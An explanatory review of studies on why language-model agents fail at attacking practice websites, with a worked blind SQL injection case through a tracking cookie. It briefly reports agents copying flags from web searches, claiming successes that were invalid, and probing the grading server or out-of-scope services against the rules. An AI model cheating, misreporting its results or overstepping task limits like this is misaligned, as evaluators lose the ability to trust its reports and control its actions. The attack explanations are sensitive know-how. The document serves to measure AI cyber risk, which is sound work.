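# Why language-model agents fail at attacking websites: wrong targets, missed signals and what the failures say about cyber risk

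## How language-model agents are tested on attacking websites

In a penetration test, the owner of a computer system asks testers to try to break in and report what they find, so that the weak points can be fixed before a hostile attacker reaches them. Websites are an obvious target because anyone can reach them and many have a database of customer records behind them. Skilled testers are expensive, and automatic scanners have not replaced them. *Modelling web hacking for reinforcement learning* (Erdődi and Zennaro, 2020) says that scanners send predefined requests, work poorly on anything complex and produce findings that a human normally has to review.

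Unlike scanners, large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read an unfamiliar page, write a short program to probe it and change the program when the reply shows that it failed. Security firms want this ability for defense, but criminals could use it too. *NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024) lists OpenAI, the US standards institute NIST and the UK's AI Safety Institute among the bodies interested in how well models attack. A model that fails a test of attacking ability looks safer than one that passes, but how much safer depends on why it failed.

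*From Assistant to Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides an attempted attack into five phases. The attacker finds the service, confirms which part of it has the flaw, obtains whatever the attack needs beforehand (a login, for instance), triggers the flaw, and checks that the attack had the intended effect. A score of solved or unsolved does not show in which phase an attempt failed.

### The agent and its limits

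A language model by itself only produces text, so testers place it in a loop. At each turn the model issues a command, ordinary software runs it and returns the output, and the model uses the output to decide what to do next. A model that acts in such a loop is called an agent. In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026) let each agent run until it printed the secret it was looking for, gave up or reached a fixed limit. The full record of a run, with the agent's reasoning, its actions and the outputs it saw, is called a trajectory. Researchers mostly learn why agents fail by reading trajectories, which is slow. Yu and colleagues, for example, went through 360 of them by hand.

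The scaffold is the software around the model: its starting instructions, the tools it can call, its memory and the limits on a run. The choice of scaffold can make a large difference to the score. *Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, 2026) tested GPT-5 in three general-purpose coding scaffolds on the same 104 practice websites with the same budget. On the first pass, the model solved 70 in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, but only 57 in OpenCode and 58 in Pi. OpenCode and Pi cost less to run, partly because they stopped exploring earlier on many of the failed attempts. A score therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold.

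Agents are also limited by their context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once. Each command and output is added to the agent's running notes, and the source of a single web page can be long, so a long run fills the window. Bouchari and colleagues' agents then summarize their earlier findings, and any detail the summary leaves out is no longer available to the model.

The step budget is the number of actions an agent may take before the software stops the run. Bouchari and colleagues set it at 50. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CyberEvolver*, gave single agents 30, following earlier work. Other evaluators limit time or money. Dhakal and colleagues, for example, limited GPT-5 to 75 cents per website. Some limit is necessary because failures are expensive. In Codex, a failed run with GPT-5 cost 51 cents on average and a successful one 15. David and Gervais (2025), in *Multi-Agent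 Penetration Testing AI for the Web*, saw the same pattern with GPT-5 in their own scaffold, MAPTA, and suggested giving up after about 40 tool calls. They add that hard targets need more exploration, so the length of a run is probably more a symptom of trouble than its cause. Under a solved-or-unsolved score, a run stopped one step short of the goal counts the same as one that made no progress.

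### What a website accepts from outside

When someone opens a page, the browser sends a request to a distant computer, called the server, which sends back a response. Erdődi and Zennaro split each message into an address, a header and a body.

The address, or URL, names the page or file the visitor wants. It often ends in parameters, which are named values such as a search term or a product number. The body contains what the visitor has typed into a form. The header contains information the browser sends without showing the visitor, such as the type of browser and the site's cookies. A cookie is a short piece of text that the server sent to the browser on an earlier visit. The browser returns it with every later request, so the site can recognize a visitor who has already logged in or put something in a shopping basket.

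An ordinary visitor sees the address and the forms but not the headers. The distinction hardly matters to an attacker, who can change any part of the request before it leaves their machine. A programmer can easily think of cookies as the site's own data because the server created their contents, but they arrive from outside like the rest of the request.

The program on the server may use any of these values. It may look up a product by the number in the address, look up a visitor by the text in a cookie, or write the browser's name into a log. If it uses a value without checking it, the sender can supply an unsafe one. A website's attack surface is all the places where it accepts data from outside. A site with two visible forms can have a much larger attack surface than those forms, because addresses, cookies and browser names also count.

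### Injection, blind vulnerabilities and oracles

A warehouse might have customers fill in the blank on a slip that reads "Bring me the box labeled ____", and a clerk who does whatever the completed slip says. The blank is meant for a label, but a dishonest customer could add a sentence after the label telling the clerk to fetch the account book from the office as well. The clerk would read the slip as one continuous text and bring both.

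Websites often build commands by inserting a visitor's data into fixed text that the programmer wrote. If the site wrongly treats some of that data as part of the command, it has an injection vulnerability, and the input that lets the data through is the injection point. In SQL injection, the command is for a database and is written in the query language SQL. *A Detailed Survey on Various Aspects of SQL Injection in Web Applications* (Kindy and Pathan, 2012) traces the flaw to insufficient checking of user input, and mentions forms, cookies and headers as inputs that attackers exploit when the checks are missing. Long-standing remedies include prepared statements, which set the command's structure before the data arrives, but injection is still a category in the 2025 edition of the OWASP Top Ten, a widely used list of security risks in web applications (CWE, *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A05:2025*).

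In the easy case, the site displays what the injected command fetched. A vulnerability is blind when an attacker can exploit it but the site never displays the result. The attacker can still learn something by injecting a command that delays the site's response if, for example, the first record in a database has a certain value, and then timing the response.

An oracle is an observable difference in a website's behavior that answers a yes-or-no question about hidden data. Kindy and Pathan describe two kinds. The website may return a different page or take longer to respond, depending on whether a statement about the database is true. In both cases the attacker infers the data without reading it directly.

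Inferring a secret from yes-or-no answers is slow because each answer gives at most one bit of information. A secret of 20 characters, each drawn at random from 64 possible symbols, contains 20 × 6 = 120 bits, so recovering it takes at least 120 answers on average, and more if some of them are unreliable. An agent with a budget of 30 or 50 steps can't ask that many questions at one per step. The questions are also useless until the agent recognizes that two nearly identical responses mean different things.

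### Capture-the-flag tests and benchmarks

Most tests are modelled on capture-the-flag contests, which security specialists have held since 1993. Each challenge is a deliberately vulnerable practice system with a secret string, the flag, hidden inside. It has one exploitable flaw, or sometimes a chain of them, and retrieving the flag proves that the attack worked. Evaluators like the format because a program can score the results. Dhakal and colleagues planted a new random flag before every run and counted a challenge as solved only if that exact string appeared in the agent's record. This prevents an agent from passing by remembering an old flag or falsely claiming success. However, the agent may still have seen descriptions of a public challenge in its training data, which random flags cannot prevent.

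Another difference from real attacks is that the contestant knows a flaw exists.

Four collections of tasks supply most of the evidence on how agents fail.

The XBOW challenges are 104 small web applications that the security company XBOW commissioned from outside penetration-testing firms. In *XBOW validation benchmarks*, Waisman (2024) announced the public release of the challenges and asked developers not to train models on them.

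NYU CTF Bench contains 200 challenges from New York University's CSAW competitions from 2017 to 2023, each worth 1 to 500 points depending on difficulty. Only 19 are web challenges; the others come from fields such as cryptography and digital forensics.

AutoPenBench (Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues, 2024) has 33 tasks, 22 in the style of a university course and 11 built around real, publicly known flaws. It divides each task into milestones so evaluators can see how far a failed run got.

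*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 40 real web applications with critical-severity flaws from the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. An agent succeeds if it does any one of eight kinds of damage, such as reading protected files or logging in as the administrator. It starts with no information about the flaw in the zero-day setting, and with the catalogue's short description in the one-day setting.

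The first scores on real flaws were low. Using 2024 models, the autonomous agent built by Gioacchini and colleagues solved 21% of the tasks in AutoPenBench, including only one of the 11 real-world tasks. A human-assisted agent solved 64% of the benchmark. In early 2025, the best agents exploited 13% of the flaws in CVE-Bench in the one-day setting, with five attempts at each flaw.

Language models do not behave identically from run to run, so the number of attempts affects an agent's score. Evaluators therefore report pass@k, the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k attempts. Dhakal and colleagues ran GPT-5 in Codex twice on the 104 XBOW challenges. The agent solved 70 each time, for a pass@1 of 67.3%, but it solved only 59 both times. It solved 81 at least once, for a pass@2 of 77.9%.

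If the agent had the same independent 67.3% chance of solving every challenge on each pass, it would have solved about 89% of them at least once in two passes. The actual figure is lower because the agent fails some challenges repeatedly, so chance does not explain all of its failures.

### From the first successes to the failure studies

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (February 2024), Fang, Bindu and colleagues reported that a language model could break into websites with no human guiding it. They set up 15 vulnerable sites in a sandbox, did not tell the agent which flaw to look for, and gave it five runs of up to ten minutes on each site. They counted a site as hacked if at least one of the five runs succeeded, reasoning that a real attacker needs to succeed only once. GPT-4 hacked 11 of the 15 sites, GPT-3.5 hacked one, and eight open-source models hacked none.

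In the most striking result, GPT-4 carried out a blind SQL injection. It extracted the layout of a database with little or no feedback from the site, picked out a username and password, and completed the attack.

Counted over single runs, GPT-4's success rate was only 42.7%, and the blind injection worked in one run of five. The agent also had detailed instructions and six public documents on web hacking, two of them about SQL injection. When Fang and colleagues removed either the documents or the detailed instructions, it exploited none of the hard flaws. They also tested the agent on about 50 real websites, chosen because they looked old and poorly maintained, and it found one vulnerability. They had also noticed that agents failed in recurring ways. Some dropped a promising approach before it had worked, and others got "stuck" on one that would never work.

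Eighteen months later, agents scored far better overall but no better on blind SQL injection. MAPTA, with GPT-5, solved 80 of the 104 XBOW challenges. It solved five of the six ordinary SQL injections but none of the three blind ones, which David and Gervais took as a sign of weakness in attacks that depend on timing. In 2026, Bouchari and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 30 of the XBOW challenges. Each model solved 19, and blind SQL injection was among the persistent failures of both. The researchers instead attribute this failure to the long exchange, which fills the context window so that the agent loses track of the attack.

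The weakness does not look like a fixed property of language models. *AWE* (Jaswal and Baghel, 2026) tested a scaffold with specialized routines for particular flaws, using Claude Sonnet 4. The scaffold solved only 54 of the 104 challenges, but Dhakal and colleagues note that it did better than MAPTA on some classes of injection.

By then researchers had begun to study the failures themselves. *MazeRunner* (2026) sorts them into five kinds, including pursuing the wrong flaw despite sufficient clues, forgetting information already found, and abandoning a correct approach too early. In November 2026 Yu and colleagues published their audit of 360 runs with GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 on flaws whose catalogue numbers the agents knew. The agents had reported 132 successes, of which 69 were valid.

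GPT-4 managed a blind SQL injection in early 2024, but GPT-5, a much stronger model, solved none of three such challenges in 2025. Chance may explain part of the gap. An agent with a one-in-five chance of success per run would fail all three about half the time if it tried each once. GPT-4 also had documents on SQL injection. Newer models have since done better, with the Codex scaffold averaging 67.3% on the XBOW challenges with GPT-5 and 92.3% with GPT-5.5.

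The tasks may also have differed in how blind they were. Fang and colleagues describe theirs as a server that returns no error messages. A site that never displays any result is harder to attack, because an agent that can see some of what it fetches has much less to infer.

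## A worked case: the flaw in a tracking cookie

Fan and colleagues describe how one agent failed at a blind SQL injection and how later versions came closer and then succeeded. Every version used Kimi-K2.5, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in early 2026 for anyone to download. The target was cookie_injection, a web challenge from the qualifying round of the 2023 CSAW competition. Shao and colleagues later included the challenge in NYU CTF Bench.

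To win, a contestant has to log in to a website as its administrator and lower the price of an item from $2.90 to $2.75. The administrator's password is in the site's database. The site puts the text of a tracking cookie into a database command without checking it, so an attacker can use the cookie for injection.

The page never displays what the command fetches. If an attacker adds a condition to the command, the page includes the greeting "Welcome back" only when the condition is true. There is no other sign, so the attacker has to work out the password from whether the greeting appears.

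### The first run

The original agent had a general-purpose scaffold with no special advice about websites. It opened the home page and read its source, then tried SQL injection in the URL parameters, examined the forms and guessed at the names of hidden directories. When these failed, it moved on to other attacks, including cross-site scripting (planting code in a page so that it runs in other visitors' browsers) and cross-site request forgery (tricking a logged-in visitor's browser into sending a request the visitor never intended). It also altered cookies whose contents it did not understand. It ran out of steps without finding the flaw, and Fan and colleagues gave the run 0 on their scale of partial progress.

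The agent's early steps were reasonable, since URLs and forms are common places for SQL injection flaws. SQL injection was the right idea, but the agent switched to other attacks after trying it on only some of the site's inputs.

Fan and colleagues identify two gaps in the agent's approach. The agent treated cookies only as the site's record of a visitor's session and didn't consider that text it put in a cookie could become part of a command. It also didn't consider solving the task by asking yes-or-no questions. Only the first gap can explain why this run failed. The agent never sent a condition through the tracking cookie, so the greeting never appeared or disappeared in response, and there was no signal for the agent to interpret.

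### Two accounts of the failure

Fan and colleagues explain the failure differently in two places. In the appendix, they say that agents usually look for injection in URLs and forms, whereas this flaw was in a cookie. In the body of the paper, they write that the agent missed the signal "hidden in encoded cookies" and spent its entire budget on a "dead-end forgery attempt". They don't specify what it tried to forge. They probably mean cookies, although the appendix also mentions cross-site request forgery.

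An agent that spends its run forging cookies, hoping the site will take it for another user such as the administrator, has found the right input but misunderstood it. It treats the cookie as proof of identity, when the weakness lies in what the site does with the cookie's text. An agent that never looks at cookies has a simpler problem, which a longer list of places to search might solve. That list would not help the agent forging cookies, because it is already looking in the right place.

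The detailed account in the appendix partly supports both. The agent worked through the URLs, forms and directories before it reached the cookies, and then it only tried to manipulate them. If that order is right, the agent cannot have used its entire budget on forgery, and the shorter account probably describes the end of the run. In both accounts, the agent never tested whether the cookie's text reached the database.

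### What the later versions noticed

After failed runs, Fan and colleagues' system revised the scaffold and the same model tried again. The first round of revision produced three versions of the scaffold. All three treated the cookie as a possible weak point, but they differed in how well they could interpret the site's replies. The weakest, which scored 25, looked for a sign of success without specifying what would count as one. A second compared the replies to true and false conditions and scored 40.

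The third scored 55. It found the tracking cookie in its second step, and in its third it found that the greeting appeared when it sent a true condition and disappeared when it sent a false one. It then checked whether it could make the site display data directly, found that it couldn't, and switched to yes-or-no questions. It had the administrator's username and three characters of the password when it reached its limit.

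A version from the second round relied on the same greeting but needed far fewer questions. It recovered the whole password, logged in, changed the price and received the flag. Fan and colleagues attribute this last gain to needing fewer questions, because the previous version had already found the way in.

The later versions succeeded with the same model, so the first failure does not show that Kimi-K2.5 was incapable of the attack. But their scaffolds reflected earlier failures on this challenge, which makes their success weak evidence that an agent would notice the cookie on a site it had never seen.

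Fan and colleagues call the successful version generation 3 in the body of the paper and generation 2 in the appendix. The appendix counts the original agent as generation 0, so the two numbers agree if the body counts it as generation 1.

The step counts are harder to reconcile. Fan and colleagues put the successful run at 18 steps, but in their step-by-step summary the agent submits the flag at step 15. Their summary of the best failed version ends at step 20, where they remark that the agent had used up 30 steps.

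The flag that Fan and colleagues print is also odd. It begins with "flag", whereas the 15 flags from the same contest that Ngo (2023) published in *CSAW 2023 Qualifications* all begin with "csawctf". Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, ran one of those 15 challenges from NYU CTF Bench and got the same flag that Ngo had published, so the benchmark did not change the format of every flag. Fan and colleagues may have invented a flag to avoid publishing the real one, or this challenge may have had its own format. Even so, the summaries look like edited retellings of the trajectories, and their order of events is probably more reliable than their exact step counts.

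### How other contestants and agents did

Cookie_injection was worth 488 points out of 500, and Fan and colleagues report that 4.1% of 1,096 teams, or about 45, solved it. A contestant explains in *CSAW '23 Qualifiers Writeup* (2023) that the number of people who solved a challenge determined its points, so the two figures are not independent signs of difficulty.

The size of the field is also uncertain. pwn.college's *CSAW Quals CTF 2024*, a page in an archive of past contests, lists 1,096 teams that scored at least one point in 2023. The contestant puts the whole field at nearly 1,500, which would lower the share of solvers to about 3%. Both counts include any teams that never opened the challenge. The contest lasted a weekend and offered many others. Ngo's team finished 37th, and Ngo does not explain a solution to cookie_injection, though a teammate may have solved it.

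pwn.college describes the competition as entry-level, for students trying to break into the field as well as for professionals who want practice. A failure that the agent shared with at least 95% of such teams does not show that it was worse at web security than a typical student team. Nor does the later success show that it was better, since the human teams did not have their methods revised between attempts by a system that had studied their mistakes.

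*HackWorld* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents built on other models on 36 web challenges, including this one. The agents operated a computer through its screen, as a person would. With 30 steps per challenge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, solving four of the 36. Claude Sonnet 4 and two open models solved none.

The recurring failures Ren and colleagues list include SQL injection attempts in which the agent never compared the site's responses, and requests that varied little in their headers, which carry cookies. These closely match the two ideas missing from the first Kimi-K2.5 run. However, Ren and colleagues describe tendencies across the whole set of challenges, and all of their models are older than Kimi-K2.5.

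### A chosen example with public solutions

Fan and colleagues chose cookie_injection as one of their "good cases" to illustrate their argument that revising the scaffold lets an agent solve challenges it would miss with the original scaffold, however often it tried. Their appendix also describes failures on two other challenges from the same benchmark, again with Kimi-K2.5, where three rounds of revision brought the agent closer but never produced a flag. A single chosen example can show in detail how a failure happens, but not how often agents overlook cookies.

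Kimi-K2.5 could also easily have been trained on an explanation of cookie_injection, because contestants routinely publish their solutions and the model came out more than two years after the contest. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes a collection of 6,188 such write-ups, covering 543 competitions from 2017 to 2025, that researchers assembled to train agents.

Lee and colleagues tested how much such exposure matters by running GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash on NYU CTF Bench and on previously unreleased challenges from five ongoing contests. The agents solved 14.4% of the old challenges and 6.3% of the new ones. The new ones may have been harder, and Lee and colleagues call their evidence suggestive.

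They also told agents running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to ignore any prior knowledge of the particular challenge. The number of solutions fell from 49 to 35 out of a possible 360. The drop is hard to interpret because a model cannot forget on command and the instruction may also have reduced its use of legitimate knowledge.

Looking up a solution during the test is a separate problem. When Lee and colleagues gave agents a web search tool, they counted 71 attempts to cheat, and in 63 of them the agent copied a flag from an outside source. According to *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026), the record of a run can show whether an agent earned a particular solution, which overall success rates cannot. In Fan and colleagues' summary of the successful run, the agent works out the password from the greeting without searching the web, though the full trajectory would be better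 evidence than an edited summary.

Kimi-K2.5 probably had not memorized the flag itself. *Reveree* (2026) gave several other models only the challenge descriptions and asked for the flags. None reproduced a complete flag from NYU CTF Bench, although Claude Opus 4.7 did so for 7.4% of the challenges in picoCTF, another public collection. But even without the flag, remembering from a published solution that the flaw was in the tracking cookie would be enough to get an agent past the point where the first agent failed.

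The first agent also ran on Kimi-K2.5 and did not get past that point. If the model's training data included a solution, the model did not reproduce it without help, though a revised scaffold might have prompted it to. Possible exposure is therefore a stronger reason to doubt the later success than the original failure.

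## Why agents look for the flaw in the wrong place

The agent that overlooked the tracking cookie had 30 steps, an unfamiliar website and no description of the flaw. Such an agent has to find out which inputs the site accepts, guess what kind of flaw one of them might have, choose which guess to try first, and decide when to move on to another. In practice these tasks overlap, and an agent may settle on a guess after reading the first page and never finish listing the inputs. A mistake in any of these tasks can lead to much the same trajectory, in which the agent makes a series of sensible attacks on something that was never vulnerable.

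### How often agents pick the wrong target

The most detailed count comes from the audit by Yu and colleagues. They set up 20 targets, most of them web applications, each with a flaw from the public CVE catalogue for 2014 to 2023. The agent received the target's address, the flaw's CVE number and a goal such as reading a particular file, but did not see the application's source code.

Three systems attempted each of the 20 targets. PentestGPT proposes commands for a person to carry out, and in this test the person ran them and returned the output without adding advice. PentestAgent runs its own commands. EnIGMA also works alone, but its developers built it for capture-the-flag challenges. Each system attempted each target three times with GPT-4.1 and three times with GPT-5.1, and 291 of the 360 runs failed.

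For each failed run, the researchers identified the phase where the main obstacle arose. If an agent chose the wrong page and then attacked it repeatedly without success, they attributed the failure to the choice of page.

| Phase in which the run failed | Failed runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the service | 18 | 6.2% |
| Confirming which part of it has the flaw | 114 | 39.2% |
| Obtaining what the attack needs beforehand | 46 | 15.8% |
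| Triggering the flaw | 102 | 35.1% |
| Checking the result | 11 | 3.8% |

The agents nearly always found the service they were supposed to attack, but in many runs they then looked for the flaw in the wrong part of it. In almost as many runs, they found the right part but failed to trigger the flaw, so looking in the wrong place is a leading cause of failure but not the only one.

Yu and colleagues also labelled the causes of each failure, and a run could have several. In 124 of the failed runs (42.6%), the agent tied the flaw to the wrong page, component or precondition. These runs overlap with the 114 in the table, but in at least ten of them the agent's main obstacle came in another phase.

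Two annotators independently labelled a trial set of 60 runs. Of the nine causes, they agreed most on this one, with a score of 0.90 after correcting for chance (1 is perfect). They agreed less (0.59) on the most common cause, failure to construct a working attack, which appeared in 80.8% of the failed runs.

These agents knew which flaw they were looking for, because the catalogue number identifies a published flaw in a named product. An agent that remembers the entry correctly also knows roughly where to look. The 42.6% therefore measures how often agents look in the wrong place for a known flaw. The audit does not measure how often they do so for an unknown flaw, which is presumably harder to locate.

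In one run, the target was Zabbix, a program for monitoring servers and networks, which had a SQL injection flaw on one of its pages. EnIGMA, running on GPT-4.1, wrongly stated that the flaw's catalogue number referred to a file-reading flaw in phpMyAdmin, a tool for managing databases. It then searched repeatedly for addresses where phpMyAdmin might be. The attempt went wrong before the agent had built any attack on Zabbix. A complete list of the site's inputs would have helped little, because the agent was looking for a different product.

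### Listing the inputs

An agent that does not know the flaw learns about a site's inputs mostly by reading its pages, which show links and forms but often not cookies or other headers. Other inputs exist only after some action, such as creating an account or putting an item in a basket, so an agent that skips the action never learns about them.

Zhu and colleagues list insufficient exploration first among the common failures on CVE-Bench. They tested three agents running GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with a limit of 30 steps. The weakest used a scaffold designed for capture-the-flag challenges. The researchers think it did badly because those challenges have a clear target, while real applications need a lot of searching. Agents also used steps outside the application. Some scanned the machine for other services, although the task named the one to attack, and some examined the server that was grading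 them, which the rules prohibited. Zhu and colleagues drew these observations from the agents' reasoning records and do not say how many runs each problem affected.

One of their successful runs is directly relevant to the cookie problem. AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent, was given the catalogue entry for a developer tool called Spin, which explained that an attacker could exploit the tool through one of the request's headers. AutoGPT corrected an early mistake about the address and carried out the attack through the header. GPT-4o could therefore use a header in an attack once the description had pointed to it. A single case can't show how often agents miss attacks they could carry out if told where to look, but it makes this a reasonable explanation for some failures.

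Such descriptions also generally helped the other two agents. The size of the benefit is unclear because Zhu and colleagues give conflicting figures. They report a best one-day result of 13% in the introduction, but in the results section they report 13% for the zero-day setting and 25% for the one-day setting.

### Guessing what the flaw is

Bouchari and colleagues measured how well agents recognize a flaw separately from how well they exploit it. They chose 30 XBOW challenges covering 14 kinds of flaw and solved them all by hand so they could recognize a correct attempt. They then ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 in their own agents, three times per challenge, and Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, once per challenge.

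In one version of the GPT-5 agent, a planner examined the site and wrote down the suspected flaw before the rest of the agent attacked. The planner was right in 23 of the 30 challenges. The agent solved 19 of those (83%) and failed to carry out the attack in the other four. Neither the researchers' agents nor Claude Code recognized the flaw in the remaining seven challenges, so seven of the agent's 11 failures happened because it didn't recognize the flaw.

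The count covers the kind of flaw, but an agent can identify the right kind and still look for it in the wrong place. In the cookie challenge, Kimi-K2.5 suspected SQL injection early but tried it on the URLs.

Three of the four failures in execution came on cross-site scripting challenges. Bouchari and colleagues say that the planner recognized all three, but that the agent consistently failed them because it had no browser in which to run the planted code. These failures were due more to the test equipment than to the model's reasoning.

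That leaves only one execution failure for everything else, which fits poorly with their view that long exchanges cause the failures at blind SQL injection and command injection (where the injected text becomes a command to the server's operating system). They describe persistent failures in five groups of challenges, which contain exactly 11 challenges in total, four of them blind SQL or command injection. If the agent failed all 11, the planner had not recognized the flaw at all in at least three of those four, and a long exchange would not explain that.

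Business logic flaws are the clearest case of agents looking for the wrong kind of thing. These flaws lie in a site's rules, not in how it handles text. In *Why Johnny Can't Pentest*, Doupé, Cova and Vigna (2010) built one into a practice website that sold photographs. A customer could apply the same discount coupon to an order repeatedly until the price reached zero. The site expects every request in this attack, so to notice the flaw, an attacker has to think about what the owner meant the coupon to do.

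The 30 challenges included three business logic flaws, one rated easy and two rated medium. Bouchari and colleagues report that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 consistently missed this kind of flaw because they searched mainly for injections and faulty settings. The models also failed the one race condition, a flaw that appears only when several requests arrive at almost the same time. Claude Code can run tasks in parallel, but it did not recognize that the challenge required it.

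Later results make it hard to accept Bouchari and colleagues' view that the shared failures are a sign of fundamental limits in how language models reason about security. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5, in a different scaffold, solved up to 91% of all 104 XBOW challenges. That leaves nine or ten unsolved, fewer than the 11 that the same model failed to solve in a subset of 30. GPT-5.5 in Codex solved 92.3%, leaving about eight. Both results show that agents can do better than 19 out of 30, but not which kinds of flaw agents still miss, so business logic may remain a weak point.

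Deng and colleagues also disagree about where the difficulty lies. They read 200 failed runs by five older agents, running on models from GPT-4o to GPT-5, as well as Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. On the XBOW challenges, they attributed 68% of failures to missing tools or knowledge. Typically, the agent in these cases described the right attack and then got the commands wrong. If they are right, agents have more trouble carrying out an attack than recognising which one is needed, whereas Bouchari and colleagues counted more failures of recognition than of execution.

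The two studies sorted failures differently. Deng and colleagues have no category for flaws the agent never recognized, so they must have counted those runs under another heading. Weaker models probably also make more mistakes with commands. As newer models make fewer of these mistakes, unrecognized flaws would account for a larger share of the remaining failures. Neither study tests that idea.

### Ranking the options and moving on

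When an agent has several plausible targets, it often tries the login form first. That choice is understandable, since the form accepts text from anyone and leads to everything else on the site, but Zhu and colleagues found that agents often focused on it too much. In CVE-Bench, 24 of the 40 applications have a login page.

Sometimes the preference helps. The catalogue entry for a payroll application describes a SQL injection on a page that lists payroll items. AutoGPT tried several kinds of attack on the main page without success, then found a second, easier SQL injection in the login form and got in as the administrator. CVE-Bench counted this as a success because it accepts any of eight kinds of damage. Over five attempts, AutoGPT did better without the descriptions than with them, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to its finding easier flaws than the ones described. But if the login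 form has no flaw, an agent that keeps attacking it uses up steps it needs elsewhere.

*PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) separately tested how well models choose what to attack. It used 12 vulnerable scenarios for which security experts had written down the correct decisions. Fixed software collected the information about each target, so the models did not have to. In one test, a model received a list of weaknesses that applied to the target, along with the last attack and the site's response, and had to choose what to exploit next. Nine models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7, scored only about 0.25 on average. A good list was clearly not enough for these models to choose well, though much stronger models have appeared since.

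The agent must also decide how long to explore before it attacks. Deng and colleagues attributed 16% of their 200 failed runs to premature commitment, in which the agent pursued one attack in depth before it had explored enough and missed easier ones. Another 12% failed mostly in the opposite way, with the agent gathering information and never acting on it. Simply telling agents to explore more would therefore make some runs worse.

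Deng and colleagues trace both errors to poor judgment of difficulty, since an agent often cannot tell whether an attack needs three more steps or 30. Once an agent has chosen badly, it also tends to repeat itself. Yu and colleagues found a repeated mistake in two thirds of the failed runs they audited.

### Tested and untested explanations

Researchers have offered or implied several reasons why agents choose the wrong target, and only some of them have faced a test.

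One explanation that has been tested is that agents lack a plan. Bouchari and colleagues ran GPT-5 with and without a separate planner, and each version solved 19 of the 30 challenges at least once. Adding the planner to a version that already checked each action before running it raised the number of successful runs only from 50 to 53 out of 90. The planner did not overcome whatever kept GPT-5 from recognizing the other flaws.

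The strength of the model matters more. In the simplest version of the same agent, GPT-4.1 solved nine challenges and GPT-5 solved 19. The percentages in the audit by Yu and colleagues imply that 72 of the 180 runs with GPT-4.1 failed after the agent tied the flaw to the wrong place or component. With GPT-5.1, the figure was 52 of 180, still more than a quarter.

Having a person type the commands did not help. PentestGPT, the only one of the three systems with a human operator, looked for the flaw in the wrong place in 55.4% of its failed runs with GPT-4.1 and 46.7% with GPT-5.1, the highest rate of the three systems with each model. But the operator followed instructions, and an expert who was free to object might have made a difference.

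The remaining explanations are plausible but untested. Agents may attack what they can see on the page. This would explain why they prefer login forms and neglect cookies, and it is consistent with the Spin case, where a written description supplied what the page did not show. It does not explain the Zabbix case, where the agent's only reason to think the product was there was a mistaken memory.

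The models' training text could explain more of the pattern. A model trained on far more text about injection through forms than through cookies would try forms first, and one trained on a lot of text about phpMyAdmin might attach the wrong catalogue number to it. Nobody in these studies examined the training text. Researchers could test the effect of location directly by putting the same flaw in a form on one copy of a website and in a cookie on another, then comparing how often agents found it. Yu and colleagues, Bouchari and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues instead each used a fixed set of targets in which the kind of flaw, its location and the rest of the site varied together.

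An agent's tools may also affect where it looks for flaws. CVE-Bench tested a team of specialized agents that had an automatic SQL injection tool. Reading the database accounted for 68% of the team's successful attacks in the zero-day setting and none of AutoGPT's. But the team and AutoGPT differed in many other ways, and a third agent used the same tool on most targets and still did badly.

An agent that relies on a tool may miss what the tool misses. Doupé and colleagues observed that the scanners of 2010 typically looked for injection points in URL parameters and forms, which is where Kimi-K2.5 looked first. But *XSS Peeker* (2014), a study of scanners for cross-site scripting, includes cookies among the inputs such tools examine. Scanners evidently differ in which inputs they examine, and no one has checked whether agents tend to miss the same flaws as the tools they run.

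### Compiled programs

Agents find flaws more easily in some kinds of target than in others. Binary exploitation means attacking a compiled program, often by corrupting its memory. In *Where Do LLM Agents Fail in Binary Exploitation?*, Fujiwara, Nishizaka and Sugiyama tested Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.3 in Codex on 28 binary exploitation challenges. All the challenges came from contests held after the models' training data ended, so the agents are unlikely to have read the solutions.

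Claude found the bug in 27 challenges but solved only 11, and GPT-5.3 found it in 26 but solved only 16. Claude had already found the bug in 16 of its 17 failures, and GPT-5.3 in ten of its 12. The largest drop came when the agents had to find where the running program stored things in memory, locations that modern systems randomize as a defense. Counting the best of three runs on each challenge, Claude got past that point in 15 challenges and GPT-5.3 in 18.

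Some of the difference may arise because the models are newer than those in the web studies, and some because the targets are different. An attacker can take a small compiled program apart and read its instructions, while an agent attacking a website from outside sees only the responses to its requests and has to guess at the code behind them. Contest programs also contain much less code to search. Fujiwara and colleagues warn that finding the bug may become the bottleneck on larger targets.

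### Whether older scanners make the same mistakes

Automatic scanners were searching websites for flaws long before language models could. If scanners miss the same flaws as agents, the weakness probably has more to do with websites than with language models.

Doupé and colleagues put 16 flaws into their photograph shop and ran 11 scanners on it, some free and some costing more than $10,000. Eight of the flaws were not found by any scanner. A group of students with average security skills found 15.

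The eight included the coupon flaw and one involving a cookie. The site identified administrators by a number in a cookie, which anyone could guess because it went up by one each time. The scanners never received this cookie because the site issued it only after an administrator logged in. They also missed a SQL injection that visitors could reach only after creating an account, even though five of the scanners created accounts.

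To test how much of this was a failure to reach the right page, the researchers included a condition in which a person first led each scanner through the vulnerable parts of the site. Some scanners then found a flaw behind an animated form that none had found alone, but the same eight flaws remained undetected. Like the language-model agents, the scanners had trouble both reaching flaws and recognizing them. *Enemy of the State*, a later paper by Doupé, Cavedon and colleagues, warns that a scanner may overlook vulnerabilities if it ignores how a site changes in response to earlier actions.

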